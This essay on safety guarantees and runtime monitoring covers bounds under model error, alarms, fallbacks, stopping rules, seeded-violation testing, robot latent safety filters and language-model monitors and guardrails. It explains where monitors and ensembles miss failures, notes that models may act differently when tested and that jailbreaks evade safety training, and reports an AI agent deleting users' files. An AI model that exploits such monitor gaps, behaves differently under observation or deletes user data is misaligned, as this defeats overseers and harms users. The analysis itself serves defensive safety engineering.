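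Some assumptions seem to be exactly true. A sandbox, for example, is either on or off, so a guarantee that depends on it should fail loudly when someone turns the sandbox off. The assumption that a robot brakes at 2 m/s² or more is a weaker example. A robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s² fully satisfies it, but only because the assumption already leaves room for error.

Kurečka and colleagues also measured how often monitors miss a wrong model. They ran simulated systems for up to 10,000 steps and counted the runs in which an ideal monitor, which knew the true probabilities, raised an alarm. Their own general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of these runs, and two monitors adapted from earlier work missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In the missed runs, a guarantee that becomes void at the first small error would have failed without warning.

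The strongest objection to graceful bounds is that if no detector can find the error, nobody knows *d* either, so B(*d*) can't be calculated. This objection can sometimes be met, because the operator needs only an upper limit on *d*. If a test would almost certainly have detected a shift of 0.1 and hasn't detected one, the operator of the file agent can rely on a harm limit of 15% instead of 5%.

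But when a test raises no alarm, that is evidence only about errors the test could have detected. Kurečka and colleagues show that one kind of monitor can miss a persistent error because it uses only the model's predicted probabilities. In their gridworlds, where a simulated agent moves between cells, a monitor that also used the agent's position detected almost twice as many mismatches.

Stopping can cause harm, as the ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi showed. But some harms happen either in full or not at all. Baheri and Wei mention deleted databases and wired payments, which no one can reverse. A defender of graceful degradation can answer that the probability of such harm still varies by degree, so a bound of 6% is better than one of 40%.

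This answer fails for very rare harms. If a guarantee limits the risk of a catastrophe to 1 in 100,000, a total variation distance of 0.01 raises the bound to 1.001%, about a thousand times the original figure. The new bound is still far from vacuous in the formal sense, but it is too high to accept for a catastrophe.

A numerical harm bound can still help staff decide which systems to check first. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually report only whether a system has violated a constraint, without estimating the probability of failure. If three file agents have harm bounds of 6%, 15% and 40%, staff would naturally start with the third.

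The ranking could be wrong, because bounds describe the worst case. In the truck tests, the setting with the tightest guarantee had the deepest intrusion. Rankings are more reliable when the bounds come from the same method and differ widely, but even then they only suggest where to look first and don't measure risk. Once several bounds have reached 100%, they can't be used to rank those cases. Still, anyone who reads "100%" can see that the guarantee has ended, which a void certificate does not show.

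A designer who proves how much of a guarantee survives a small error in its assumptions need not rely on the same formula for every large error, and can still set a limit beyond which to stop relying on it.

### Combining the two

In the combined design, the designer states a tolerance, proves a bound that holds within it, and provides an alarm at its edge and a fallback for anything beyond it.

We can try this on the robot that must not cross a painted line. With α = 2, a push of δ metres per second carries it at most δ/2 metres over the line, and there is a wall 0.3 m behind the line. The designer chooses a tolerance of 0.4 m/s:

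| Push | What the bound allows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 m/s | At most 0.2 m over the line | Keep working and record the push |
| 0.4 to 0.6 m/s | At most 0.3 m over the line, as far as the wall | Raise the alarm and drive to a parking place |
| Above 0.6 m/s | A collision with the wall | The robot should already be parked |

If the push grows by 0.1 m/s every second, the robot has two seconds after reaching the edge before the bound stops ruling out a collision. If the robot takes a second to detect the change, it has one second left to get away. The tolerance must therefore end early enough for the robot to detect the change and respond while the bound still rules out a collision.

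For systems that run on probabilities, Kurečka and colleagues provide the alarm. In their running example, an agent moves along a row of cells, and the model allows each move to succeed with a probability anywhere from 65% to 85%. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the model. With one of their bets, its money is multiplied by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when the agent slips. Even at the 85% limit, the average multiplier is

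0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

so the monitor cannot expect to gain if the model is right. A wind that the model leaves out then raises the true success rate to 95%. The average multiplier becomes 1.065, and the money tends to grow.

The monitor raises an alarm once it has 20 units. A bettor who cannot gain on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. With this bet, the wind would typically trigger the alarm after about 67 moves to the right. The full method spreads its money over 300 betting strategies, so those that exploit the model's actual error end up with most of the money. In the tests where the model was right, the method's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

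The same theory could supply an alarm for Baheri and Wei's certificate. They call their allowance for history dependence, η, a "declared tolerance". The certificate holds as long as the real probabilities for every call stay inside the enlarged confidence sets, which is the kind of condition these monitors test. Such a monitor also raises an alarm immediately if it detects an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability. This would catch a tool outcome missing from the designer's list, but only after it had happened once, and a single deletion may already do the harm. Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated systems, not software agents, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

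An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) treats the fallback as a separate mode whose safety designers establish in advance, rather than as one more action for the system to propose. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot carrying a mug can put it down when its path is blocked, but only if it can reach a suitable surface.

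*Physical AI* also warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the normal mode and the fallback. The robot at the line could have this problem, because a floor slippery enough to make it slide towards the wall may also prevent it from driving to its parking place. The designer should look for a fallback that does not depend on the failed assumption, such as a mechanical stop in front of the wall.

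Conditions inside the tolerance also need monitoring, or people will come to accept them as normal, as they did with O-ring erosion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests tracking how often the safety filter steps in and how often the robot has to replan. A steady rise can reveal a shrinking margin before conditions exceed the tolerance.

### Where to put the edge

Combining the designs still requires choosing where the tolerance should end. That limit has to lie within the range where engineers have checked the proof's conditions. It should come before the extra risk outweighs the disadvantages of stopping, but be far enough out for a detector to register. Sometimes no limit meets all three requirements.

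For the file agent, a shift of total variation distance *d* adds at most *d* to the risk of a wrong deletion. If a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad as stopping one task, stopping could be worthwhile as soon as *d* exceeds 0.01. But the tests on image data raised an alarm only at a measured distance of about 0.025, even with 10,000 new images. An alarm at 0.01 would need far more data, and the agent could delete files wrongly while the office collected it.

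Reducing the harm would help more than improving the detector. If the office keeps backups and a wrong deletion is only ten times as harmful as stopping, the edge moves out to 0.1. A test on 10,000 tasks could detect a shift of that size.

Some errors cannot be measured, such as a definition of harm that leaves out someone's photographs. It seems better to limit the damage these errors can do than to set aside part of the risk budget for them, because the amount would be a guess and would make the final figure look more precise than it is. For instance, a backup can restore photographs that nobody thought to protect. But it will not help when an unforeseen harm is irreversible, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

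### When to stop

An alarm at the edge may be false, and stopping for every alarm may cost more than it saves. If we compare expected costs, the system should stop when

q × r × H > C

Here q is the probability that the alarm is real, and r is how much continuing raises the probability of harm if the alarm is real. H is the size of the harm, and C is the loss from stopping, measured in the same units.

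In the service that handles 10,000 tasks a day, only 8% of alarms were real, so q = 0.08. If r = 0.3, continuing has an expected loss of 0.024H. The system should stop when this exceeds C, the loss from stopping, which happens when H is above about 42C. It should therefore stop if H = 100C, where the expected loss is 2.4C, and continue if H = 10C, where it is 0.24C.

A second opinion can reverse the answer. When two independent detectors agreed, about eight alarms in nine were real:

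| | H = 10C | H = 100C |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, q = 0.08 | 0.24C, continue | 2.4C, stop |
| Two detectors agree, q = 0.89 | 2.7C, stop | 27C, stop |

The value of r is often the hardest to know, since a void guarantee puts no limit on it, but the rule can still give an answer. With one detector and H = 10C, the expected cost of continuing is at most 0.8C even if r = 1, so the system should continue whatever r is. With H = 100C, it should stop if r is above 0.125.

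The rule doesn't cover failures that trigger no alarm. It also offers only two choices, when slowing down or asking a person to check might lead to smaller losses. It treats C as fixed, although stopping one robotaxi costs much less than stopping hundreds at once. And it counts harm to bystanders the same as a cost to the company, so a company that pays C but not H has a reason to understate H.

The rule also applies to each alarm separately, so it doesn't account for risk that builds up over repeated alarms. With q × r = 0.024, an operator who continues after 30 independent alarms has a 52% chance of causing harm at least once. Continuing may still be the right policy if H = 10C, because 30 stops would cost 30C and the expected harm is only 7.2C. But if the organisation could not survive the harm even once, expected harm is the wrong basis for the decision.

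Finally, the answer depends on who estimates q and r. Feynman found that working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. If each group had used its figure for q × r, the engineers would have cancelled a launch whenever H exceeded 100 times C, and the managers only when H exceeded 100,000 times C. An organisation should therefore agree on how to estimate q and r before an alarm sounds, when nobody is waiting to launch.

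## How to test each kind of guarantee

Operators can get the figures in the stopping rule from tests instead of relying on judgement, as NASA did. In these tests, they deliberately make assumptions false in a place where failure does no lasting damage. To test graceful degradation, they make an assumption wrong by known amounts and compare the harm with the promised bound. To test a loud failure, they break the assumption completely and time how long the alarm takes to go off.

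### Dose-response tests

Testers can study a guarantee the way pharmacologists study a drug at increasing doses, treating model error or distribution shift as the dose and harm as the response. They choose several sizes of error, look for the most harmful error of each size, and plot the harm against the bound B(*d*).

Take the robot that must not cross a line, with its limit of δ/α. With α = 2 and a top retreat speed of 0.4 m/s, long test runs under a steady push would give:

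| Push (m/s) | Promised limit | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.2 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| 0.5 | 0.25 m | Keeps drifting until the push stops |

A tester who stopped at 0.3 m/s would find that the results matched the formula perfectly and might expect it to hold at 0.5 m/s. Testers should therefore keep increasing the dose past the stated tolerance until something breaks. They can then locate the cliff by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the highest passing dose and the lowest failing one. Four more runs would narrow its position to a range of about 0.01 m/s.

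When the harm is a probability, each dose needs many runs. For the file agent, the bound at a total variation distance of 0.1 is 15%. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong files in 34 of 200 test tasks, or 17%. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the true rate is above about 13%, so the bound could still be right. If the agent deletes the wrong files in 45 tasks, the true rate is above about 18% at the same confidence, which refutes the bound. Either the proof is wrong or another assumption has also failed. Testers who try many doses should repeat any test that appears to refute the bound, because when the true rate is exactly at the bound, about one result in 20 could do so by chance.

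Shifts of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. The file agent has an error rate of 2% in ordinary folders and 32% in folders with links. Moving another tenth of the tasks to folders with links raises its overall error rate from 5% to 8%, while moving all tasks to ordinary folders lowers it to 2%. Both shifts have a distance of 0.1. Testers who find little harm may therefore simply have missed the harmful direction. On Baheri and Wei's grid, for example, only the adversarial controller revealed a measurable risk.

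Some bounds depend on such a search. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) studies a bound on a classifier's error under distribution shift. Computing it means searching for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. If the search misses the largest disagreement, the bound is too low, and the true error can exceed it. The paper therefore tests the bound on deliberately difficult data as well as natural shifts.

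Testers can also choose the wrong scale for the dose. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, defined the nominal size of a fault in its experiments as the share of a component's definition that the fault changed. A measure based on traffic predicted the results better. Likewise, a complete change to a command that the file agent never uses matters less than a small change to its delete command. But if the bound uses total variation distance, the test has to use it too, even if another scale would predict the harm better.

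Graded tests are useful even without a bound. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, using images corrupted at five levels of severity. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell further below what a perfect choice of images to skip would have achieved, because the classifiers were more often confidently wrong. But no theorem uses these severity levels as its distance *d*, so the results cannot confirm or refute a formula for B(*d*).

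A bound can also hold at every dose and still be too loose to use, like the truck's guaranteed limit of −202.50 m. Testers can reasonably judge looseness against the operator's own limit on harm. If the office can accept wrong deletions in 10% of tasks, and the worst rate that testers can find at a distance of 0.1 is 8%, a bound of 15% would stop an agent that may well be acceptable. The testers should search harder for a worse direction before concluding that the bound is too loose.

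### Seeded violations

To test an alarm, testers need cases in which they know that an assumption is false. They can create these by breaking each named assumption in turn, in a copy of the system. For the file agent, a plan might start like this:

| Assumption | How to break it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs in a sandbox | Turn the sandbox off | The agent refuses to start |
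| The designer has listed every outcome of each call | Make "create folder" fail in an unlisted way | The agent halts before its next call |
| The tracked facts capture all relevant history | Remove one fact from the state | A check on the logs flags the omission |
| The mix of folders stays the same | Send mostly folders with links | An alarm sounds within a set number of tasks |

Testers count how often the alarm fails to sound after an assumption is violated. To count false alarms, they also need runs in which every assumption holds but conditions vary as much as in normal use. To get *q* for the stopping rule, an operator must combine these two rates with an estimate of how often the assumption fails in practice. Testers can estimate *r*, the extra probability of harm, by letting some seeded runs continue after the alarm.

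The alarm also has to leave enough time to start the fallback. Testers can find the deadline by replaying the same fault and starting the fallback a little later each time until it fails. Suppose a robot's brakes weaken, and it avoids a collision only if the fallback starts within 1.2 seconds. An alarm after 0.9 seconds leaves 0.3 seconds, which is enough for a computer but not for a person. An alarm after 1.3 seconds counts as a miss. Testers should report the shortest margin as well as the average, because an average of two seconds can include cases with no time left.

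Seeding can show which of two detectors works better. After Baheri and Wei removed the confirmation fact, their original check measured an effect of 0.18 and flagged four of seven combinations. A version that also considered the previous action measured a larger effect, 0.63, but flagged only two combinations, because the extra detail split the data into groups too small for a clear result.

Comparisons between designs are more precise if every design faces the same faults. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, replays each fault against every design and examines the cases where the fault damaged one design but not another. It also records how long each design takes to reach a safe state.

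Without seeding, a clean result may mean only that the test is weak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this argument about tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If a test provokes harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the test instead provokes harm from 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5. Measuring the 90% requires a positive control, which is a model that testers know to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. The control helps less if the model under test can detect that it is being tested.

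### How many clean trials are enough

An alarm that catches every seeded violation may still miss later ones. If it misses a fraction *p* of violations, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is 5% when the miss rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a test has no misses in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

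| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,050 | 0.29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the rate of any event that has not occurred in testing. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, none of 20 components wrongly passed a check, and the paper reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% rather than a rate of zero. Baheri and Wei saw no harm in 1,050 filtered tasks, so the average rate of harm across their seven controllers is at most 0.29% by the same calculation.

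One miss raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. An alarm that misses one of 300 violations could have a true miss rate of 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% would take about 470 trials with no further misses. A designer also needs a separate set of trials for each assumption, since catching 300 sandbox violations doesn't show that the alarm will catch changes in the mix of folders. Testing five assumptions at the 1% level takes 1,500 trials without a miss.

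Detecting rare harms takes far more prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that does harm in 0.1% of cases has a 59% chance of doing no harm in a 520-prompt test. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model does harm in 0.01% of cases.

Trials also provide less evidence if they resemble each other. If testers replay 30 faults ten times each, they have 300 runs but only 30 different faults. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, which raises the limit from 1% to about 1.9%. If the ten replays of each fault always give the same result, ρ is 1 and the 300 runs are equivalent to only 30.

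Readers of a safety report can apply the rule only if they know what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without the number of trials may not even mean zero events, because it could be rounded. In the reports the paper examined, neither Anthropic's count nor Google's is a number of independent trials. Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts for Gemini, depending on the task.

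The method of detection matters too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. A seeded violation helps answer this question because the testers know there was something to find.

### Filters for a robot with a wrong world model

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests both approaches on the same tasks, using robots that judge safety from camera images. Each robot has a world model, a neural network trained on recordings. It compresses an image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts the next latent state for any action. The robot learns a value function V like the drone's, but from runs that the world model simulates, so V can be wrong if the world model is wrong.

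All the filters in the comparison hand control to a learned fallback when the next state looks unsafe. They differ in how they look for errors in the world model:

| Filter | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | None | Trusts V as it is |
| UNISafe | An ensemble of networks disagrees about the next state | Treats the state as a failure once disagreement passes a threshold |
| ACoFi | The safety of an action turns out lower than V predicted | Demands a higher predicted safety |
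| Cao and Bansal's filter | The predicted state differs from the observed one | Acts on the worst state within the recent range of error |

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, which trains five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree beyond the random variation each network predicts. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for this disagreement so that most of the familiar runs stay below it for most of their steps. A state above the threshold counts as a failure, just like a collision, so the reachability analysis steers the robot away from unfamiliar states before it reaches them.

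In one test, Seo and colleagues kept a danger zone entirely out of a simulated car's training data, a clear example of a seeded violation. They then moved the threshold:

| Threshold | Unsafe states that the filter rated safe | Safe states that it rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
| As calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold doubled the false alarms, but raising it by the same amount made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states. Testing on familiar data alone could not have shown this sharp drop in detection, because those data contain no unsafe states.

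Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot infers from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent distances between the two into a radius, which grows when predictions are repeatedly off. The filter searches the latent states within this radius of the next prediction and bases its decision on the lowest V it finds. Suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the most dangerous direction. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.15 used in the simulated arm experiment, so the robot carries on. With a radius of 2, the lowest value is 0.1, so the fallback takes over.

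This makes the robot more cautious by degrees, but it does not give a function B(*d*) for harm. Cao and Bansal write that the method "does not provide formal safety guarantees", and they prove a limit only on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their real robot, that limit is 45% of steps plus an amount that shrinks over a longer run, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The proof also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which distribution shift can make false.

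### A slippery road

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car that could steer but not change its speed. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. In the run they describe, the existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. Their filter detected larger prediction errors as soon as the car entered the zone and steered it away in time.

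The networks in UNISafe's ensemble all wrongly predicted that the car would move at its usual speed in the slippery zone, because they had learned from recordings without one. Their predictions differed about as little inside the zone as outside, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the crash.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found another reason why ensembles can miss errors. The researchers started a common type of world model in unfamiliar states and had it predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks. The ensemble's networks disagreed at first, but their disagreement soon fell to its normal level while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions tended to drift back towards familiar states, where the networks agreed, even though the real robot would have been somewhere else. When the model received a new camera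 image at every step, its initially large errors shrank. This supports checking predictions against observations, as Cao and Bansal do.

Agreement among an ensemble's models can hide other failures as well. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that a planner in a driving simulator avoided no obstacles unless it received their coordinates, while its ensemble's disagreement distinguished obstacles no better than chance. A single model's confidence can also hide failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 15 models for satellite images under distribution shift and found confident errors in an average of 9.9% of test images. A rule that refers only uncertain cases to a person would miss these errors.

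ACoFi failed on the slippery road for a different reason. After each step, it compares the predicted safety of an action with a newer estimate, but both estimates come from what the robot learned inside the world model. On the slippery road, both were too optimistic but consistent, so the warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

This had not shown up in ACoFi's original tests, in which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*) randomly changed a simulated car's speed and steering at every step. With both changes, ACoFi averaged 2.4 unsafe steps in a run of about 600, compared with 3.4 for a filter with a fixed threshold. Some of these changes were larger than the slippery zone's, up to twice the normal speed, but they averaged out over time, whereas the slippery zone always made the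 car faster. The direction of the error may therefore have mattered more than its size.

Huriot and colleagues also used the learned value function to decide which steps were unsafe, so their count would have left out any unsafe step that the function misclassified as safe. A dose-response test needs a measure of harm that does not come from the system under test, such as actual collisions.

### A vase and a tomato

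Cao and Bansal next used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained its world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which failed. Without added disturbance, their filter had the fewest failures and completed the task about as often as the others.

They then introduced two kinds of shift. One changed the time that the world model assumed between steps from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2. The other delayed the camera images by two or four steps. Under these shifts, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the fallback kept taking over and the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi, although it also left more tasks unfinished than it had without the shifts.

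Which result is better depends on how bad it is to stop. Because a stalled arm can try again and a broken vase is permanent, an owner who cares mainly about the vase should prefer UNISafe here. Seo and colleagues had found a milder version of the same trade-off when an arm had to pull a block out of a stack. Compared with LatentSafe, UNISafe reduced failures from 30% to 20% but raised unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%.

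The last experiment used a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. A run failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. The researchers had recorded 20 successful and 20 failed runs for each of three conditions, and they replayed every recording with each of the four filters, making 480 runs in total. A failed run counted as rescued if the filter intervened and prevented the failure.

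| Condition | LatentSafe and ACoFi | UNISafe | Cao and Bansal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar throws | Many rescues | Many rescues | Many rescues |
| A sudden, forceful throw | Few rescues | Many rescues | Many rescues |
| Camera images ten steps old | Far fewer rescues than with familiar throws | Far fewer rescues than with familiar throws | Many rescues |

With old images, the best of the other filters made 50% fewer rescues than Cao and Bansal's. In the run they show in detail, UNISafe's alarm never went off. Cao and Bansal suggest this is because an old image still looks familiar, so the ensemble's predictions agree even though the arm has already moved. Their filter kept detecting a mismatch between the predicted and observed states, and the mismatch rose sharply as the dustpan tipped.

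The replays probably made UNISafe look better than it would in normal operation. The arm followed recorded movements, so UNISafe could not get stuck in a cycle of interventions as it had in simulation. The samples were also small. Even a filter that rescued all 20 failed runs in one condition could have a true miss rate of 14%.

Cao and Bansal's filter takes about 40 milliseconds of computing time per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. This fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second, but a faster robot might have to react before the search finishes.

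These experiments do not settle whether a gradual response is better than a threshold, because UNISafe also uses different warning signs from Cao and Bansal's filter. UNISafe's ensemble gave little warning with old images, so a gradual response would probably have failed too. With the simulated arm, the ensemble gave too many warnings, and a gradual response might have prevented some of the stalling. A cleaner comparison would use the same measurement of prediction error for both filters, with one stopping when the error passed a threshold and the other becoming more cautious as the error grew.

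### Shifts that nobody tried

Dose-response tests and seeded violations, like Baheri and Wei's check on the Markov assumption, can disprove a claim but never prove it, because testers can apply only the errors they have thought of. The engineers of Ariane 5, for example, probably would not have tested for an overflow in a number they believed could not get too large.

More trials of the same kind do not help. Suppose the file agent always deletes the wrong files in shared folders but passes 300 tests, none of which involves a shared folder. If 90% of next month's tasks involve shared folders, the harm rate will be at least 90%, even though all 300 results were correct. Kaur explains that a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in use without an assumption that links the test cases to the real ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives risk limits for AI agents from tests,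 calls these transport assumptions and warns that audits do not test them.

Designers can make the gap smaller by asking people outside the team to choose some of the faults and keep them secret until the final test. If the alarm catches 99% of the faults its designers knew about but only 70% of the secret ones, the lower figure is probably the better guide to new problems.

Records of past failures can also show how incomplete the list is. Suppose an operator has recorded 40 failures, and six of them were each the only one of its kind. A standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at about 6 in 40, or 15%. The estimate assumes that future failures arise in the same way as past ones, which may stop being true when the operator installs a new model or gives the agent a new tool.

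## Which design serves the oversight of learned AI systems

Operators of language models often install new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was deleting users' files in July 2026, and by November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. An operator who spends four months measuring one model's error rate may finish just as its successor arrives. This favours guarantees that hold whichever model is running, such as Baheri and Wei's certificate, because a guarantee derived from one model's behaviour has to be derived again for the next.

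Trained models also make harm harder to define. A drone's failure set is every position below floor level, but nobody has a formula for an offensive reply. Designers therefore train a classifier to recognise one, and the classifier's mistakes become part of the definition. Safeguards built from similar models may miss the same failures. Unlike a mechanical part, a model may also behave differently when it is being watched or tested.

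### Reachability inside a language model

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the kind of analysis used for the drone to text. Its method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will enter the failure set within a given time.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and passes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. BRT-Align uses the list from layer 20 for the latest token as the state. It assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the text continues without randomness.

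A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets gives the probability that the text so far is offensive. The safety margin is 0.5 minus this probability, and the value V is the lowest margin from the current token to the end of the reply. For a reply of four tokens, this might give:

| Token | Probability that the text so far is offensive | Margin | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
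| 3 | 70% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

V is already negative at the first token, when the text is still harmless. But while the model is writing, the later margins don't exist, so a neural network has to estimate V from the current state. Karnik and Bansal train one version on stored replies, working backwards from the end and setting each V to roughly the smaller of the current margin and the next V. A simpler version learns only the final margin, so in the example it would learn 0.1 for every token and miss the insult in the middle.

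The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated V is zero or less. The operator can then stop the reply or let BRT-Align steer it. BRT-Align steers by trying small random changes to the layer-20 numbers, keeping the change with the highest estimated V, and letting the model continue from there. It changes nothing if V is above a chosen threshold.

The drone's V was calculated for the worst disturbance at every moment. BRT-Align estimates a V that includes no disturbance and predicts only what the model will write if nobody intervenes, so it leaves no margin for anything that pushes the model off that path.

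### What the monitor caught

Karnik and Bansal compared BRT-Align with SAP and RE-Control, two earlier methods that also treat text generation as a dynamical system. For the model Llama 2 7B, the monitors performed as follows:

| Monitor | Offensive replies flagged | Inoffensive replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, trained backwards | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, final margin only | 96.0% | 84.0% |
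| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

BRT-Align is the most useful of these. Across five models, the version trained backwards first raised its alarm at about the 7th to 12th token on average, which Karnik and Bansal describe as 7 to 10 tokens of warning. But it flagged a quarter of the inoffensive replies. If one reply in 100 is offensive, only about 4% of the replies it flags would be offensive. Some of the false alarms may have been for replies that turned offensive and then recovered, because the test counted only the classifier's verdict on the finished text.

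With so many false alarms, steering is a more practical response than stopping. The next table covers only prompts that had produced offensive replies, and gives the share that became inoffensive:

| Model | BRT-Align, trained backwards | Better of the two earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 48% |
| Ministral 8B | 69% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% |
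| Falcon-7B | 54% | 30% |

The steered replies were less related to their prompts. In one example, a disturbing question became one about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The range from 85% to 54% also matters to anyone who replaces models often, because a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on the next.

### "Guaranteed" without a proof

Karnik and Bansal write that if the lowest margin ahead is zero or less, the model is "guaranteed to produce a harmful completion". This is true by definition for the exact V. The monitor relies on several further assumptions, none of which is proved.

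Greedy decoding is the easiest assumption to check. Chatbots commonly choose at random among likely tokens, so one state can lead to many replies. If the most likely reply is polite, the exact V for greedy decoding is positive even when one in 50 replies is offensive. BRT-Align's state is also incomplete, because it keeps only the latest list of numbers while the model draws on stored information about all the earlier tokens. This is the same problem as history dependence in the file agent, and nobody has estimated its size here.

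The classifier is an even weaker foundation. It recognises offensive language, so politely worded instructions for a crime could pass. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) would need other classifiers. The experiments cannot reveal the classifier's mistakes because the same classifier defines the failure set, supplies the training data for V and scores the steered replies.

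Finally, V is an estimate, and no one has proved a limit on its error. If the error were known never to exceed *e*, an operator could reject every prompt with an estimated V of *e* or less and guarantee that the exact V of every other prompt was above zero. Steering makes such a limit harder to find, since it moves the model into states that may never have occurred in the training data.

If the classifier is good enough and nobody needs the reply at once, the operator can let the model finish in private, run the classifier on the whole text, and show the reply only if it passes. This is simpler because it needs neither greedy decoding nor a learned V, though it delays the reply and wastes some computation. It works because text does no harm until someone reads it, so it fails for an agent whose outputs are actions.

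### Recovering instead of refusing

Guardrails, the filters that companies put around language models, usually respond to danger by refusing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that a model steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns a monitor and a fallback together. It defines failure by outcomes in the world, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, so it does not need a classifier of harmful text.

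ReGuard is a small language model that learns by trial and error in a simulator. In the driving task it reads a written description of the car's surroundings and chooses left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive the whole way:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| One that reads the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
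| Trained on a language model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The guardrails then served as filters that take over from another model only when their monitors detect danger. A version of LlamaGuard, a widely used refusal guardrail, had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. It reached the goal no more often than the unfiltered models did. A single copy of ReGuard improved all three models it was tried on.

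Adding a fallback to LlamaGuard barely helped, even though the better of the two fallbacks could drive the course well by itself. LlamaGuard's monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm when a crash was already unavoidable. Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the fallback, so designers who build the two separately can end up with a good alarm and a good fallback that don't work together.

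ReGuard's monitor wrongly rated as safe 44% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. It has no certificate, and a failure rate of nearly 19% in simulation would be unacceptable on a road.

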